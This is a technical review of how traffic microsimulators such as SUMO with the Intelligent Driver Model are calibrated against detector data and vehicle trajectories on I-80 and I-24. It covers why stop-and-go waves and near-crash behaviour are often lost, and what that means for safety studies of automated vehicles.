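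The recording is missing some demand because the cameras covered only 503 m of road and did not capture vehicles queuing before the entrance. This might explain why the simulated traffic was wrong near the entrance, but it is harder to see how it would make congestion too heavy near the exit.

A small error in spacing could produce both. If each simulated driver in a queue takes up 10 per cent less road than a real driver, the same number of cars forms a shorter, denser queue that ends further downstream. Fitting each driver's spacing should prevent this, but the models were fitted using recorded leaders, and in the simulation they followed other models.

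Unrealistic merging and other lane changes may well be why the models lost the upstream spread of congestion. A car that squeezes into a short gap forces the driver behind to brake, and the slowdown travels upstream. If simulated drivers change lanes in the wrong places or wait for comfortable gaps, the simulation will have too few of these slowdowns, or have them in the wrong places, even if every driver follows the car ahead realistically.

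The comparison of raw and repaired data supports this suspicion. Repairing the paths had very little effect on the car-following parameters, because the IDM smooths out much of the noise when it simulates a follower. It did change the lane-changing parameters and the correlations between them. Parameters from the repaired data brought the simulated congestion closer to the real congestion, which Montanino and Punzo attribute mainly to lane changing. Since the car-following parameters barely changed, car-following alone does not explain the mismatch.

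Punzo and colleagues called the simulation from repaired data only slightly better, and congestion still did not spread fully upstream. Lane changing did not necessarily cause this remaining mismatch. A researcher could separate the effects of lane changing and car following by replaying the recorded lane changes while the models control only car following, then doing the reverse.

The I-80 site is also short. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *Calibration and validation of models describing the spatiotemporal evolution of congested traffic*, note that stop-and-go waves typically develop over 5 to 10 km. Waves usually travel at about 17 km/h and cross the site in less than two minutes. The experiment can show that simulated drivers failed to pass congestion along, but it provides little evidence about how waves start and grow.

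### Waves without lane changes

Experiments on a single lane exclude lane changing. Stern and Shang (2021), in *Modeling stochastic human-driver car following behavior in oscillatory traffic conditions*, used recordings of 20 people driving round a 260 m circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed even though the track had no bottleneck. They fitted three models to each driver in one run of the experiment, simulated all 20 drivers together and compared the simulated traffic with another run. They added a little random noise to each vehicle's speed every second to help waves start.

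Two of the models, in which the driver's acceleration depends on the gap and the speed difference to the car ahead, reproduced the waves. The conference version, *Calibrating Heterogeneous Car-Following Models for Human Drivers in Oscillatory Traffic Conditions*, reports that the third model, the IDM, needed substantially more noise to produce the same waves. The fitted parameters may explain why. Some drivers got a maximum acceleration *a* of up to 14 m/s², far beyond any ordinary car, and in the criterion above a large *a* makes the line of cars more stable. Apparently the search found values that suited single drivers but made them absorb disturbances too well.

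So car-following can lose waves by itself, and the I-80 result is no reason to assume that a better lane-changing model would fix everything.

In *Improving the Intelligent Driver Model by Incorporating Vehicle Dynamics*, Salles, Oswald and Reuss (2024) fitted three models to 486 drivers whom a drone had filmed pulling away from a traffic light in Stuttgart: the IDM, an extended IDM with reaction and start-up delays, and the Krauss model, SUMO's default. They then simulated the fitted drivers on a 3.4 km loop, briefly closing a short section of it every 250 seconds. In this case, the model with the smallest errors for individual drivers, the extended IDM, was also the only one that produced stop-and-go waves. But the data contained only drivers starting from a standstill in a city, and most of the fitted models made waves travel too fast.

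In the same researchers' simulation of the original junction, the opposite failure occurred: a model matched the total flow, but its drivers behaved unrealistically. In the real traffic, an average of 17.50 vehicles per lane crossed in each cycle of the traffic light. The fitted Krauss model averaged 17.43, the closest of any fitted model, but had 13,829 collisions in 43 green phases. Its average error for individual drivers was only 2 per cent larger than that of the IDM, which had 36 collisions. Salles and colleagues attribute the Krauss model's collisions to the way it handles drivers with different braking rates and long intervals between decisions. The IDM had collisions even though it is described as collision-free. Its formula assumes that drivers react continuously, but in this study the interval between a driver's decisions was one of the fitted parameters.

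### Measured behaviour as model input

Parameters measured directly from drivers, without fitting, can also produce a model that fails to match aggregate traffic data. Schrader, Al Abdraboh and Bittle (2023), in *Comparing Measured Driver Behavior Distributions to Results from Car-Following Models*, used radar at a junction in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, to measure accelerations, decelerations, headways and free-flow speeds. They then used the distributions as parameters in a SUMO model of two junctions. Long queues formed in the turning lanes, traffic locked up, and the model failed the GEH test on one of the approaches. With SUMO's default parameters, which are the same for every driver, the model met the GEH limit in 94 per cent of the comparisons.

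The main reason is that a model parameter can share a name with a measured quantity but mean something different. The measured accelerations averaged 0.89 m/s², but a in the IDM is a maximum, and actual accelerations are usually lower. When Schrader and colleagues entered the measured values as a, simulated drivers accelerated at only 0.3 m/s² on average. With the default of 2.6 m/s², they averaged 0.6 m/s², which is closer but still too low. The simulation also omitted any correlations between the measured parameters. Only 48 vehicles had a usable acceleration, deceleration and headway, so the researchers drew each value separately, as in the I-80 simulations with false queues.

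This is a warning about using raw measurements, and it is weaker evidence against properly fitted parameters. But fitted parameters have a related problem when the traffic changes. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) tested five models, using parameters from earlier studies mostly of fast traffic, on 1.94 hours of real driving in congestion near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Refitting reduced the errors of all five. In the IDM, whose parameters supposedly describe a driver's habits, it raised the desired headway from 0.97 to 2.05 seconds and lowered the comfortable braking rate from 2.18 to 0.50 m/s².

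Even the refitted models did not reproduce some common driving habits. Drivers often coasted with their foot off both pedals, or let the idling engine pull the car along at walking pace, while the simulated drivers kept adjusting their speed to the car ahead. Hou and colleagues simulated one follower at a time behind a recorded leader, so they could not tell how these differences affect a whole queue. A driver who coasts through a short gap in traffic instead of speeding up and braking again may well damp a wave that a simulated driver would pass on.

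The five refitted models also had similar errors, but Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues argue in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models* that such comparisons are a misleading basis for choosing a model. One model may fit some drivers well and another may fit others, and pooling the errors hides these differences. Punzo and colleagues instead compare models on each path separately, and add that realistic congestion should emerge from the simulated driving.

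### Models that reproduced the waves

Some models fit individual drivers and also produce realistic waves. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Car following behavioral stochasticity analysis and modelling*, studied lines of 25 cars on a 3.2 km road in Hefei, China. The leader drove at a constant speed, and the others followed normally without overtaking. Speed fluctuations grew along the line, quickly at first and then more slowly. In many standard models without randomness, the growth starts slowly and then speeds up, as it does for the dip with a gain of 1.05. In a simple model by the traffic theorist Gordon Newell, each driver copies the path of the car ahead after a fixed delay, so the gain is exactly 1 and fluctuations stay the same size.

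Tian and colleagues let the delay in Newell's model vary randomly. Each driver then adds a little independent noise to the fluctuations of the car ahead, and the standard deviation of speed grows with the square root of the number of cars, so it is twice as large for the fourth follower as for the first, and five times as large for the twenty-fifth. This growth matched the experiment well. The model also fitted individual drivers in a separate five-car experiment and reproduced two kinds of congestion recorded on the US 101 freeway in Los Angeles, one with waves and one without.

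This shows that a simple formula can work at both levels, though with different parameters. For the 25-car experiment, the researchers chose values that matched the growth of the fluctuations and the length of the line, with a noise parameter of 0.055 seconds. In the two illustrated fits to individual drivers, it was 0.01 seconds. The US 101 simulations used the larger value and different assumptions for each pattern about how often drivers slowed down to look at roadworks. Nobody put the values fitted to single drivers into the simulation and got the right waves, which is what the I-80 experiment attempted.

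A model can also make waves too strong. Treiber and Kesting simulated a jam on the German A5 near Frankfurt and compared the waves with detector data. The IDM's waves moved upstream at the right speed, but they came every 6 minutes instead of every 10 and grew too fast. In about 12 minutes, they became more than 7 times as large, compared with 2.7 times on the real road. Changing its parameters did not help much. A model whose drivers have reaction times and look several cars ahead got the growth right and produced waves every 8 minutes.

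Treiber and Kesting consider detector data well suited to such tests because the gaps between individual cars vary so much from driver to driver that they barely help to tell a good model from a bad one. Wang and colleagues, working on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, fitted the driver models directly to detector data instead of only testing them against it.

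## Interstate 24, where the best fit to detectors did not give the best traffic waves

An analyst who fits a simulator to detector data has to choose which parameters to adjust and which measurement to match. Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations. They adjusted the five IDM parameters in experiment 1, five of SUMO's lane-changing parameters in experiment 2, and all ten in experiment 3. They did each experiment three times, matching flow (a), speed (b) or occupancy (c), so in experiment 3.b they adjusted all ten parameters to match speeds. Parameters they did not adjust kept their SUMO defaults, and all drivers in a simulation were identical.

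### A test with known answers

The researchers started with an artificial freeway so that they could compare the fitted parameters with the true ones. The road has two lanes and is 1,300 m long, and traffic from an on-ramp merges between the 800 m and 1,100 m marks. Simulated detectors before, in and after the merging zone recorded each lane in 50-second intervals for eight minutes. The researchers then searched for parameter values that would reproduce these recordings. They kept the demand and the road layout correct, so only the simulated drivers' behavior could be wrong.

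With SUMO's defaults, drivers accelerated and braked much harder than the true ones, queues cleared too quickly, and no jam formed at the on-ramp. All nine fits reproduced the jam at least roughly. The table shows the results when the search could adjust all ten parameters.

| Parameter | True value | 3.a (flow) | 3.b (speed) | 3.c (occupancy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 30.55 m/s | 31.45 | 31.61 | 30.53 |
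| Smallest gap | 2.5 m | 1.87 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| Desired headway | 1.4 s | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.43 |
| Eagerness to change lane to stay on route | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Willingness to let others in | 1.0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Willingness to accept short gaps | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
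| Eagerness to change lane for speed | 1.0 | 1.14 | 3.76 | 1.90 |
| Eagerness to keep right | 0.5 | 4.03 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Experiment 3.b had the lowest errors of the nine experiments in flow, speed and density, both at the detectors and over the whole road. It also recovered the headway to within 0.05 seconds. But its parameter for how eagerly drivers change lanes to gain speed was almost four times the true value, even though SUMO's default is the true value. Perhaps the parameter has little effect in a jam, where drivers can't gain much speed by changing lanes. It would matter more in lighter traffic, where an automated vehicle in this simulator might meet far too many drivers cutting in to get ahead.

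Part of the error may come from the search. Each experiment ran the simulator about 15,340 times and reached its iteration limit without converging. Experiment 1.b was supposed to minimise the speed error at the detectors but ended at 5.74 mph, while 1.a reached 5.40 mph by matching flow. Both could choose from the same settings, so 1.b missed at least one better option. A longer search might also have improved the lane-changing parameters, but it would not necessarily have found the true ones, because wrong parameters often scored better than the true ones even when Shanto and colleagues tried every combination on their grid.

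### Three hours on the real road

Wang and colleagues simulated a 3.5-mile (5.6 km) stretch of westbound Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with two on-ramps and one off-ramp. The simulation covered 5 to 8 am on 13 November 2023, while the morning jam was building up. Roadside radar units had recorded each lane every 30 seconds. The researchers averaged the recordings over 5 minutes to remove noise and fitted the simulator to data from five detector sites.

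The table shows the experiments that matched flow or speed and what Wang and colleagues saw on maps of speed over space and time.

| Experiment | Flow error at detectors (vehicles/h per lane) | Speed error at detectors (mph) | Speed error over whole stretch (mph) | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.a | 229 | 29.37 | 29.92 | pattern missing |
| 1.b | 492 | 14.78 | 19.92 | best onset, spread and wave frequency |
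| 2.a | 364 | 24.46 | 23.60 | pattern missing |
| 2.b | 528 | 11.61 | 16.65 | starts at the wrong on-ramp, spreads too little |
| 3.a | 213 | 18.80 | 18.50 | pattern missing |
| 3.b | 305 | 8.51 | 15.34 | starts in the right place, builds up too slowly |

Experiment 3.b had the lowest speed error at the detectors, 8.51 mph, and also matched the differences between lanes best. Experiment 1.b had a speed error of 14.78 mph and the second-largest flow error of all nine, but Wang and colleagues judged it better at reproducing where congestion started, how fast the queue spread and how often waves occurred. They judged the waves by eye from maps of one morning's traffic and give no measurements of them.

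The simulated drivers in Experiment 1.b rarely moved left to make room at the on-ramp, so cars piled up in the right lane. An analyst studying merging collisions would have reason to distrust the simulation, even though its traffic waves were good.

The comparison over the whole stretch, which Wang and colleagues call a validation, did not use data independent of the calibration. They interpolated the speeds between detectors from data collected at the same five sites on the same morning. The density comparison did not distinguish the experiments that produced a jam from those that did not, since all nine had an error between 32.92 and 33.02 vehicles per mile per lane.

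### Why a simulator without waves can score well

Over the whole stretch, experiment 3.a had a lower speed error than 1.b, although 3.a missed the congestion pattern and 1.b reproduced it best. RMSE can easily produce this ranking, because it penalises a mistimed wave more than a missing one.

Suppose the speed on a real road alternates between 10 and 50 mph, with equal time at each. A simulator with a constant speed of 30 mph is always wrong by 20 mph, so its RMSE is 20 mph. A second simulator has waves of the right size and frequency, but they arrive a quarter of a cycle late. It is right half the time and wrong by 40 mph the other half, so its RMSE is 28 mph. To beat the simulator with no waves, the second simulator's waves would have to be within an eighth of a cycle of the real ones. Since waves start partly by chance, no set of parameters can reliably achieve that.

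Minimising RMSE may therefore produce simulated drivers who smooth waves out. In the experiment by Shanto and colleagues, errors in the recovered maximum acceleration were largest when the true value was small, which is also when waves tend to grow fastest. The smallest true value was at the bottom of their grid, so any error in recovering it had to be an overestimate, which would tend to make the simulated traffic calmer.

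Averaging removes many waves before the search begins. Shanto and colleagues note that waves can be as short as 230 m and that a 5-minute average would erase them. At a typical wave speed of 17 km/h, such a wave passes a detector in about 49 seconds, so six fit into one of the intervals Wang and colleagues used. Reproducing the jam could improve a simulator's fit, but reproducing the short waves in it could hardly do so, which means Experiment 1.b's wave frequency was at least partly luck.

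### Why flow was the worst guide

The three experiments that matched flow all failed to reproduce the congestion pattern on I-24, including 3.a, which had the lowest flow error of the nine. Wang and colleagues say this happened because a low flow can mean either a few fast cars or many slow ones.

In the IDM, the same drivers can produce the same flow at two steady speeds. Flow depends only on the average time between cars, so a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour has one car every 3 seconds. With the parameters from experiment 1.b and cars 5 m long, this happens at 98 km/h and at 20 km/h. At 98 km/h the gaps are 77 m, because drivers close to their desired speed do little to close them. At 20 km/h the gaps are only 12 m, but cars take so long to cover the gap and their own length that they still pass 3 seconds apart.

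Speed separates the two streams, and so does occupancy, because a car covers the detector for 6 per cent of the time in the fast stream and 29 per cent in the slow one. Wang and colleagues conclude that speed is generally the most useful measurement, but the evidence on I-24 is mixed. When they adjusted only the IDM parameters, matching occupancy gave a lower speed error over the whole stretch than matching speed (18.68 against 19.92 mph).

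Another reason to distrust a good match in flow is that it partly reproduces the simulation's own inputs. Wang and colleagues used measured counts to set how many vehicles entered the simulation. A simulator that lets them all through without delay will reproduce most of the counts further down the road, however its drivers behave. One on-ramp lacked a working sensor, so the researchers worked out its demand from counts downstream.

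### The drivers behind each fit

The fitted parameters may explain why the experiments differed so much. The table applies the string stability criterion for the IDM, aT² + vT√(a/b) ≥ s₀ + vT, to traffic at 10 m/s. It also gives the gap a driver keeps at a steady 20 m/s.

| | 1.a (flow) | 1.b (speed) | 3.a (flow) | 3.b (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired headway T | 0.82 s | 1.79 s | 1.19 s | 1.85 s |
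| Maximum acceleration a | 3.91 m/s² | 1.07 m/s² | 3.98 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | 1.68 m/s² | 3.89 m/s² | 1.00 m/s² | 3.89 m/s² |
| Left side of criterion | 15.1 m | 12.8 m | 29.4 m | 18.6 m |
| Right side of criterion | 10.5 m | 19.8 m | 13.6 m | 20.8 m |
| String stable at 10 m/s | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gap at 20 m/s | 19.5 m | 41 m | 30 m | 41 m |

The simulated drivers damped disturbances when matched to flow but amplified them when matched to speed. Experiment 1.b misses the string-stability criterion by the widest margin, which fits the judgment that its waves were the best. Merging cars also keep creating new slowdowns, so the criterion doesn't fully explain the waves. In the artificial test, 3.c had string-stable drivers by the same calculation, but Wang and colleagues still saw stop-and-go waves near its on-ramp.

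Headways also matter. With the short headways in 1.a, a lane can carry nearly 3,000 vehicles an hour, so the simulated road probably never reached capacity. The long headways in 1.b lower that limit to about 1,580, which may explain both why a jam formed and why the simulated counts were so far from the detector counts.

For a safety analyst, the most worrying difference is in the gaps. In the earlier example of a leader who brakes to a stop, a follower at 20 m/s with a reaction time of one second needs a gap of 20 m. Experiments 1.a and 1.b were fitted to data from the same detectors on the same morning, yet every driver from 1.a would just hit the car ahead, while every driver from 1.b would stop with 21 m to spare.

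Neither set of values is likely to be right, because real drivers on I-24 differ from each other and the simulated drivers don't. Some of the values also look more like products of the search than descriptions of how people drive. Several are at or near the edge of the permitted range, and 3.b's desired speed of 40.23 m/s (90 mph) is slightly outside it. As in the artificial test, none of the searches converged.

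### The AutoTune benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested one calibration method. Hickert and colleagues built a benchmark, AutoTune, to compare several methods on the same roads with the same metrics. They found that papers proposing a new method rarely compare it with earlier ones. Even when papers use the same type of method, such as a genetic algorithm, they nearly always use their own version of it.

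The benchmark has three simulated roads. The small one is the artificial freeway from Wang and colleagues, and the medium one is their stretch of I-24. The large one covers about four miles of I-24 in both directions, slightly further upstream on the westbound side. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes the permanent camera system that records traffic there. Its 276 cameras, on 40 poles, track vehicles' positions 25 times a second, according to *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

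AutoTune uses recordings of about 600,000 vehicles from ten weekday mornings in November and December 2022. No radar data were available for those days, so Hickert and colleagues placed virtual detectors where the real ones stand and counted the recorded vehicles passing them every 30 seconds. They therefore have both the averages that a highway agency would have and the records of individual vehicles from which those averages were calculated.

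Ji and colleagues explain that the cameras lose vehicles under bridges and behind trucks, which leaves gaps in individual paths and can make one car appear in the data as several. They consider the recordings good for mapping waves but unsuitable for studying how one driver follows another over a long distance. The supply of data is growing quickly. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 trajectories from mornings between May and July 2024, and Hickert and colleagues plan to add later releases to AutoTune.

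They compared five methods:

- **SUMO default:** keeps the standard driver parameters and estimates only the trips.
- **MA-IDM:** fits the IDM to individual trajectories and gives a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value.
- **Genetic algorithm:** tries many settings, keeps the best and recombines them.
- **SPSA:** changes all the parameters at once by small random amounts and moves in the direction that reduces the error.
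- **Simulation in the loop:** the method of Wang and colleagues.

Each method gets three scores. The count error is the RMSE of the vehicle counts at the detectors. The speed error is the average percentage error in speed over cells of 400 m and 10 seconds. The headway error is a Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated headways would have to shift, on average, to have the same distribution as the real ones. For streams A and B in the constructed example, the count and speed errors would be zero, but the headway error would be 1.2 seconds, since every headway of 0.8 or 3.2 seconds differs from 2.0 by 1.2 seconds. Hickert and colleagues pair the headway error with studies of safety, the speed error with studies of congestion, and the count error with studies of throughput.

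The results for the small road, averaged over several runs, are:

| Method | Count error | Headway error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO default | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| MA-IDM | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation in the loop | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

SPSA had the lowest count error, 3.59, but its speed error was 18.1 per cent. Simulation in the loop had a count error of 3.71 and a speed error of only 5.2 per cent. The difference in counts is well within the variation between runs, whose standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.66, but the difference in speeds is many times larger than that variation. An agency that checked only counts would have no reason to prefer one simulator to the other.

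The methods are harder to rank on headways because their scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. SPSA and the genetic algorithm tied on headways even though SPSA was better on counts and worse on speeds, so neither the count score nor the speed score predicted the headway score.

MA-IDM, the only method that fits individual trajectories, had a larger count error than SUMO's uncalibrated defaults. This resembles the result on Interstate 80, where models fitted driver by driver did not reproduce the congestion. The Interstate 24 result is weaker evidence because MA-IDM adjusts only the car-following parameters, while the genetic algorithm and SPSA also adjust lane changing, trips and simulation settings.

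### Waves that vanished at large scale

The simulation of the small road covers eight minutes and 400 vehicles. As Hickert and colleagues moved to longer roads, longer periods and more vehicles, the simulated waves became less realistic, and on the large road they disappeared. The genetic algorithm reproduced the speeds reasonably well on a day when the large road was congested throughout, but it failed to reproduce the stop-and-go waves that occurred on another day.

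Chance cannot explain this failure, because random variation would change the timing of the simulated waves without removing them. Hickert and colleagues attribute it to the larger scale, which gives errors more time and road over which to accumulate. The error measures' bias toward smooth traffic may also contribute, but the researchers did not test this.

They also changed settings that calibration papers usually leave out, such as the simulation's time step or how much drivers differ. Changes of 10 per cent could more than double the speed error. In one example, changing only the time step visibly changed the pattern of waves. In SUMO, the time step also sets the drivers' reaction time unless the analyst chooses that separately. A longer step means slower reactions, which can determine whether a disturbance grows or dies out.

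Hickert and colleagues describe this as part of a calibration illusion, in which undocumented manual choices pass for automatic calibration. Two analysts can use the same published method and detector data but get different simulated traffic because they chose slightly different time steps or warm-up periods. A regulator given such a simulator as evidence would need its complete settings as well as the name of the calibration method.

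Detector errors add to the problem. When the researchers added 5 per cent random noise to the data for the small road and calibrated again, the quality of the simulated traffic dropped quickly. Real detectors also have errors, and nobody knows the true values on a real road.

These results come from an unfinished working paper dated 18 August 2026, and no newer version was available by early December. It gives scores only for the small road. Scores for the medium and large roads are still to come, as is a test with realistic detector noise on the large road. The evidence that waves are lost at large scale therefore comes from maps of simulated speeds, and the maps for the medium road are from Wang and colleagues. The working paper also describes the medium test inconsistently, first as three hours of radar data and elsewhere as one hour of synthetic traffic. An earlier version, presented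 at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2026, covered a single road.

### Why missing waves matter for safety

A stop-and-go wave is in effect a queue that moves backwards, towards the drivers approaching it. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) reports that some waves travel as far as 50 km. Ji and colleagues found that on the morning of 22 November 2022, speed in the carpool lane of I-24 dropped from 60 mph almost to a standstill within 40 seconds. They calculated this from smoothed speeds, so some drivers probably braked harder.

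Travel time is a poor guide to how much speeds vary. Ji and colleagues calculated travel times through the camera-covered stretch between 6 and 9 am. The carpool lane had the shortest average trip, 7.9 minutes, but also the largest variation in speed.

There is some evidence that such variation leads to crashes. Zheng, Ahn and Monsere (2010), in *Impact of traffic oscillations on freeway crash occurrences*, studied the evening rush hour on 12 miles of Interstate 5 in Portland, Oregon. They started with 242 crashes and excluded those in free-flowing traffic, those with an impaired driver, and those with unusable detector data or no reliable crash time. This left 82, of which 71 were rear-end crashes. They compared the traffic before each crash with traffic at the same place on days without a crash, under similar weather and congestion.

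The standard deviation of speed before the crash mattered more than the average speed. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each extra unit of standard deviation raises the likelihood of a rear-end crash by about 8 per cent. If this relation holds over a wider range, 10 more units roughly double the likelihood (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2). A simulator could reproduce the average speed in a jam without reproducing this difference in crash likelihood.

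The variation was measurable because the detectors reported every 20 seconds. So aggregate data can contain information that matters for crashes, as long as the intervals are short.

Other researchers disagree about the link. In *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes*, Kockelman and Ma (2010) examined 30-second data from several Southern California freeways and found no evidence that speeds or their variation trigger crashes. Zheng and colleagues attribute earlier contradictions to coarse data and to mixing congested with free-flowing traffic, but 30-second data are hardly coarse. Their own study covered 82 crashes on one road, which is too few to resolve the disagreement.

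There is clearer evidence that queues are dangerous. *Characterizing Interstate Crash Rates Based on Traffic Congestion Using Probe Vehicle Data* (Mekker, Remias and colleagues, 2020) compared crashes on Indiana interstates with speeds from vehicles that report their positions. Crashes per mile of road per hour were 23 times as frequent in congestion as outside it in rural areas, and 21 times as frequent in urban areas. Crashes also cause queues, as on I-24, where a severe rear-end crash in the carpool lane led to about an hour and a half of congestion. But in about 90 per cent of Indiana's congestion crashes in 2014, the queue had been there for at least five minutes before the crash.

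*Characterizing Interstate Crash Rates Based on Traffic Congestion Using Probe Vehicle Data* reports that, across all Indiana interstates in 2014, the hourly crash rate was 24 times as high in congestion as in uncongested traffic. Traffic was congested, at or below 45 mph, for only 1.2 per cent of the hours of operation, weighted by distance, which implies that roughly 23 per cent of crashes happened in congestion. Because these rates are per hour, not per vehicle, and congested hours are also busy, the risk to each driver rises by less than a factor of 24, though extra traffic alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Commercial vehicles were involved in 87 per cent of the fatal crashes at the back of a queue, compared with 39 per cent of those in free-flowing traffic. A simulator with one type of driver and one type of vehicle, like the one Wang and colleagues fitted, cannot represent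 that difference.

A single automated vehicle tested in background traffic without waves would rarely have to brake for a queue moving towards it, so it might pass without facing one of the more dangerous situations on a freeway. The effect on a forecast for a whole road is harder to predict. The simulated human drivers would have too few conflicts, leaving less for automated vehicles to improve, but the forecast would also miss any new waves the automated vehicles create.

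The problem is worse for vehicles designed to calm traffic, because a simulator that produces no stop-and-go waves cannot show whether the vehicles reduce them. Hickert and colleagues mention an experiment that put 100 controlled vehicles on the camera-covered stretch of I-24 to study their effect on traffic. The preparations included a calibrated simulation.

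## The US test of near-crashes in a simulator fitted to average speeds and volumes

In the I-24 experiments, researchers judged simulated traffic mostly by its speeds, counts and waves. In a 2017 test for the US Department of Transportation, Xyntarakis and colleagues instead examined how individual vehicles drove in a simulator fitted to average speeds and volumes. They counted 2,585 near-crashes in half an hour of simulated traffic, and some vehicles braked harder than any real car can. But the simulator did not fit the averages very well, and many of the near-crashes may have been hard braking when no collision was likely.

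Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2016), in *Active Transportation and Demand Management (ATDM) Trajectory-Level Validation*, had described the problem behind the test. Developers base the driver models inside simulators on the paths of individual vehicles but validate the results mostly on aggregate measures.

### How well the simulator fitted the averages

The traffic data come from the same I-80 site as the experiment by Punzo and colleagues, but from 5:00 to 5:30 pm, when the road was heavily congested. The researchers fed the recorded demand into a simulator they do not name. The real jam began beyond the filmed stretch, so they added a slow zone just past its end. They then calibrated the model to average volumes and speeds as far as their resources allowed.

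The simulated vehicles averaged 14.1 mph and the real ones 15.2 mph. Xyntarakis and colleagues write that the model would probably count as sufficiently calibrated if judged by average speed alone. But two errors partly cancel out in that average. About a tenth of the simulated vehicles drove at close to 40 mph, mostly in the carpool lane, while fewer than 1 per cent of the real ones exceeded 40 mph. The other nine-tenths of the simulated vehicles must have averaged about 11 mph. The median speed was about 8 mph in the simulator and 12 mph on the road.

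Even that difference could pass a common acceptance test. At the median speeds, a vehicle takes 141 seconds to cover the 503 m in the simulator and 94 seconds on the real road. The 47-second difference is within the one minute that the 2004 targets allow.

In maps of speed over space and time, simulated speeds outside the carpool lane were mostly below 10 mph, while real speeds ranged up to 30 mph. Stop-and-go waves were also much harder to make out in the simulation. An input error contributed to these differences: the carpool lane's traffic entered the simulation in the lane beside it and moved over after about 400 feet. Xyntarakis and colleagues acknowledge that such an error may be unacceptable in a model for practical use.

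### Time to collision

The first safety test compares how much time drivers spend at each time to collision. The table covers only moments when the time to collision was below 14 seconds. The repaired recordings are the ones from 4:00 to 4:15 pm that Punzo and colleagues had cleaned.

| Time to collision | Simulator | Raw recordings | Repaired recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 s | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
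| 1 to 2 s | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 to 3 s | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 to 6 s | 21.6% | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| 6 to 14 s | 76.4% | 77.9% | 86.7% |

In the simulator, 0.5 per cent of this time is below 2 seconds, compared with 0.6 per cent in the repaired recordings, so the simulator looks realistic at the dangerous end. It has nearly twice as much time between 3 and 6 seconds as the repaired recordings, though the earlier quarter-hour may have had different traffic. The simulated drivers look too safe against the raw recordings, where the share below 2 seconds is 3.0 per cent, but errors in the recorded positions create false near-collisions there, even after averaging the data over one second.

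The percentages also don't show how often drivers closed in on the vehicle ahead. The two columns could match even if simulated drivers did so twice as often as real ones.

### Counting near-crashes

In the second test, a crash is any contact between two vehicles. A near-crash is braking at more than 1g (9.8 m/s²), or at more than 0.5g with a time to collision under 2 seconds. Xyntarakis and colleagues compare the results with rates from the 100-car study.

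| | Simulated events | Reported rate per million miles | Rate if vehicles drove 1,150 miles | 100-car study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 52,980 | 3,500 | 9 |
| Near-crashes | 2,585 | 34,238,325 | 2.2 million | 214 |

The reported rates imply that the simulated vehicles drove only 75 miles in total. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the researchers' hard-braking figures imply about 1,150 miles. About 3,600 vehicles crossed the site's 503 m of road in the half-hour, which similarly comes to roughly 1,120 miles. If the vehicles drove 1,150 miles, simulated crashes were about 390 times as frequent as crashes in the 100-car study, and near-crashes about 10,500 times as frequent. The researchers summarize both as three orders of magnitude more frequent.

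The baseline is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) covers about 2 million miles of everyday driving, so most of it was unlike a jam on I-80. The crash rate is based on only 16 crashes. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the study counted any physical contact as a crash, including hitting a kerb at over 35 mph. People identified the study's near-crashes by watching video, while a program identified the simulator's by applying thresholds. Xyntarakis and colleagues warn in the companion framework that such thresholds can produce many false positives in field data.

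The repaired I-80 recordings contain no collisions but 475 "safety events" in about 640 vehicle-miles. At the rate found in the 100-car study, that distance would have produced 0.14 near-crashes. Per mile, the simulator had only about three times as many near-crashes as the real road had safety events. This comparison is rough because Xyntarakis and colleagues do not define the 475 events. The same data contain 477 observations with a time to collision under 2 seconds, so the events may mostly be these observations, which would count whether or not anyone braked hard.

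In the simulator, by contrast, 2,583 of the 2,585 near-crashes were counted because a vehicle braked at more than 1g. The other two were the only cases, out of 2,400 of braking between 0.5g and 1g, that coincided with a short time to collision. Xyntarakis and colleagues do not report how many of the harder brakings also did. The companion framework requires both hard braking and a short time to collision for a near-crash, so by that definition the total could be anywhere from 2 to 2,585.

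### Braking harder than a car can

The count of hard brakings is informative on its own because it can be compared with what cars can physically do. According to the framework, a modern car can brake at about 1g on a dry road, and only a collision produces more than 2g. At 2g, a car doing 14 mph would stop within a metre.

| Braking | Simulated cases | Simulated cases per mile | Instrumented car, cases per mile |
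|---|---|---|---|
| over 2g | 136 | 0.12 | none |
| 1g to 2g | 2,447 | 2.13 | none |
| 0.5g to 1g | 2,400 | 2.08 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from a car with sensors that research assistants drove on I-80 and nearby streets in 2016. They covered about 470 miles of freeway, judging by the 14 hard brakings recorded there. At the simulator's rate, they would have braked harder than 1g more than a thousand times. They knew the car was recording them and may have driven more gently than usual, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

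Simulated vehicles braked at more than 2g about once every 8 miles, which is clearly unrealistic even without a comparison with real drivers.

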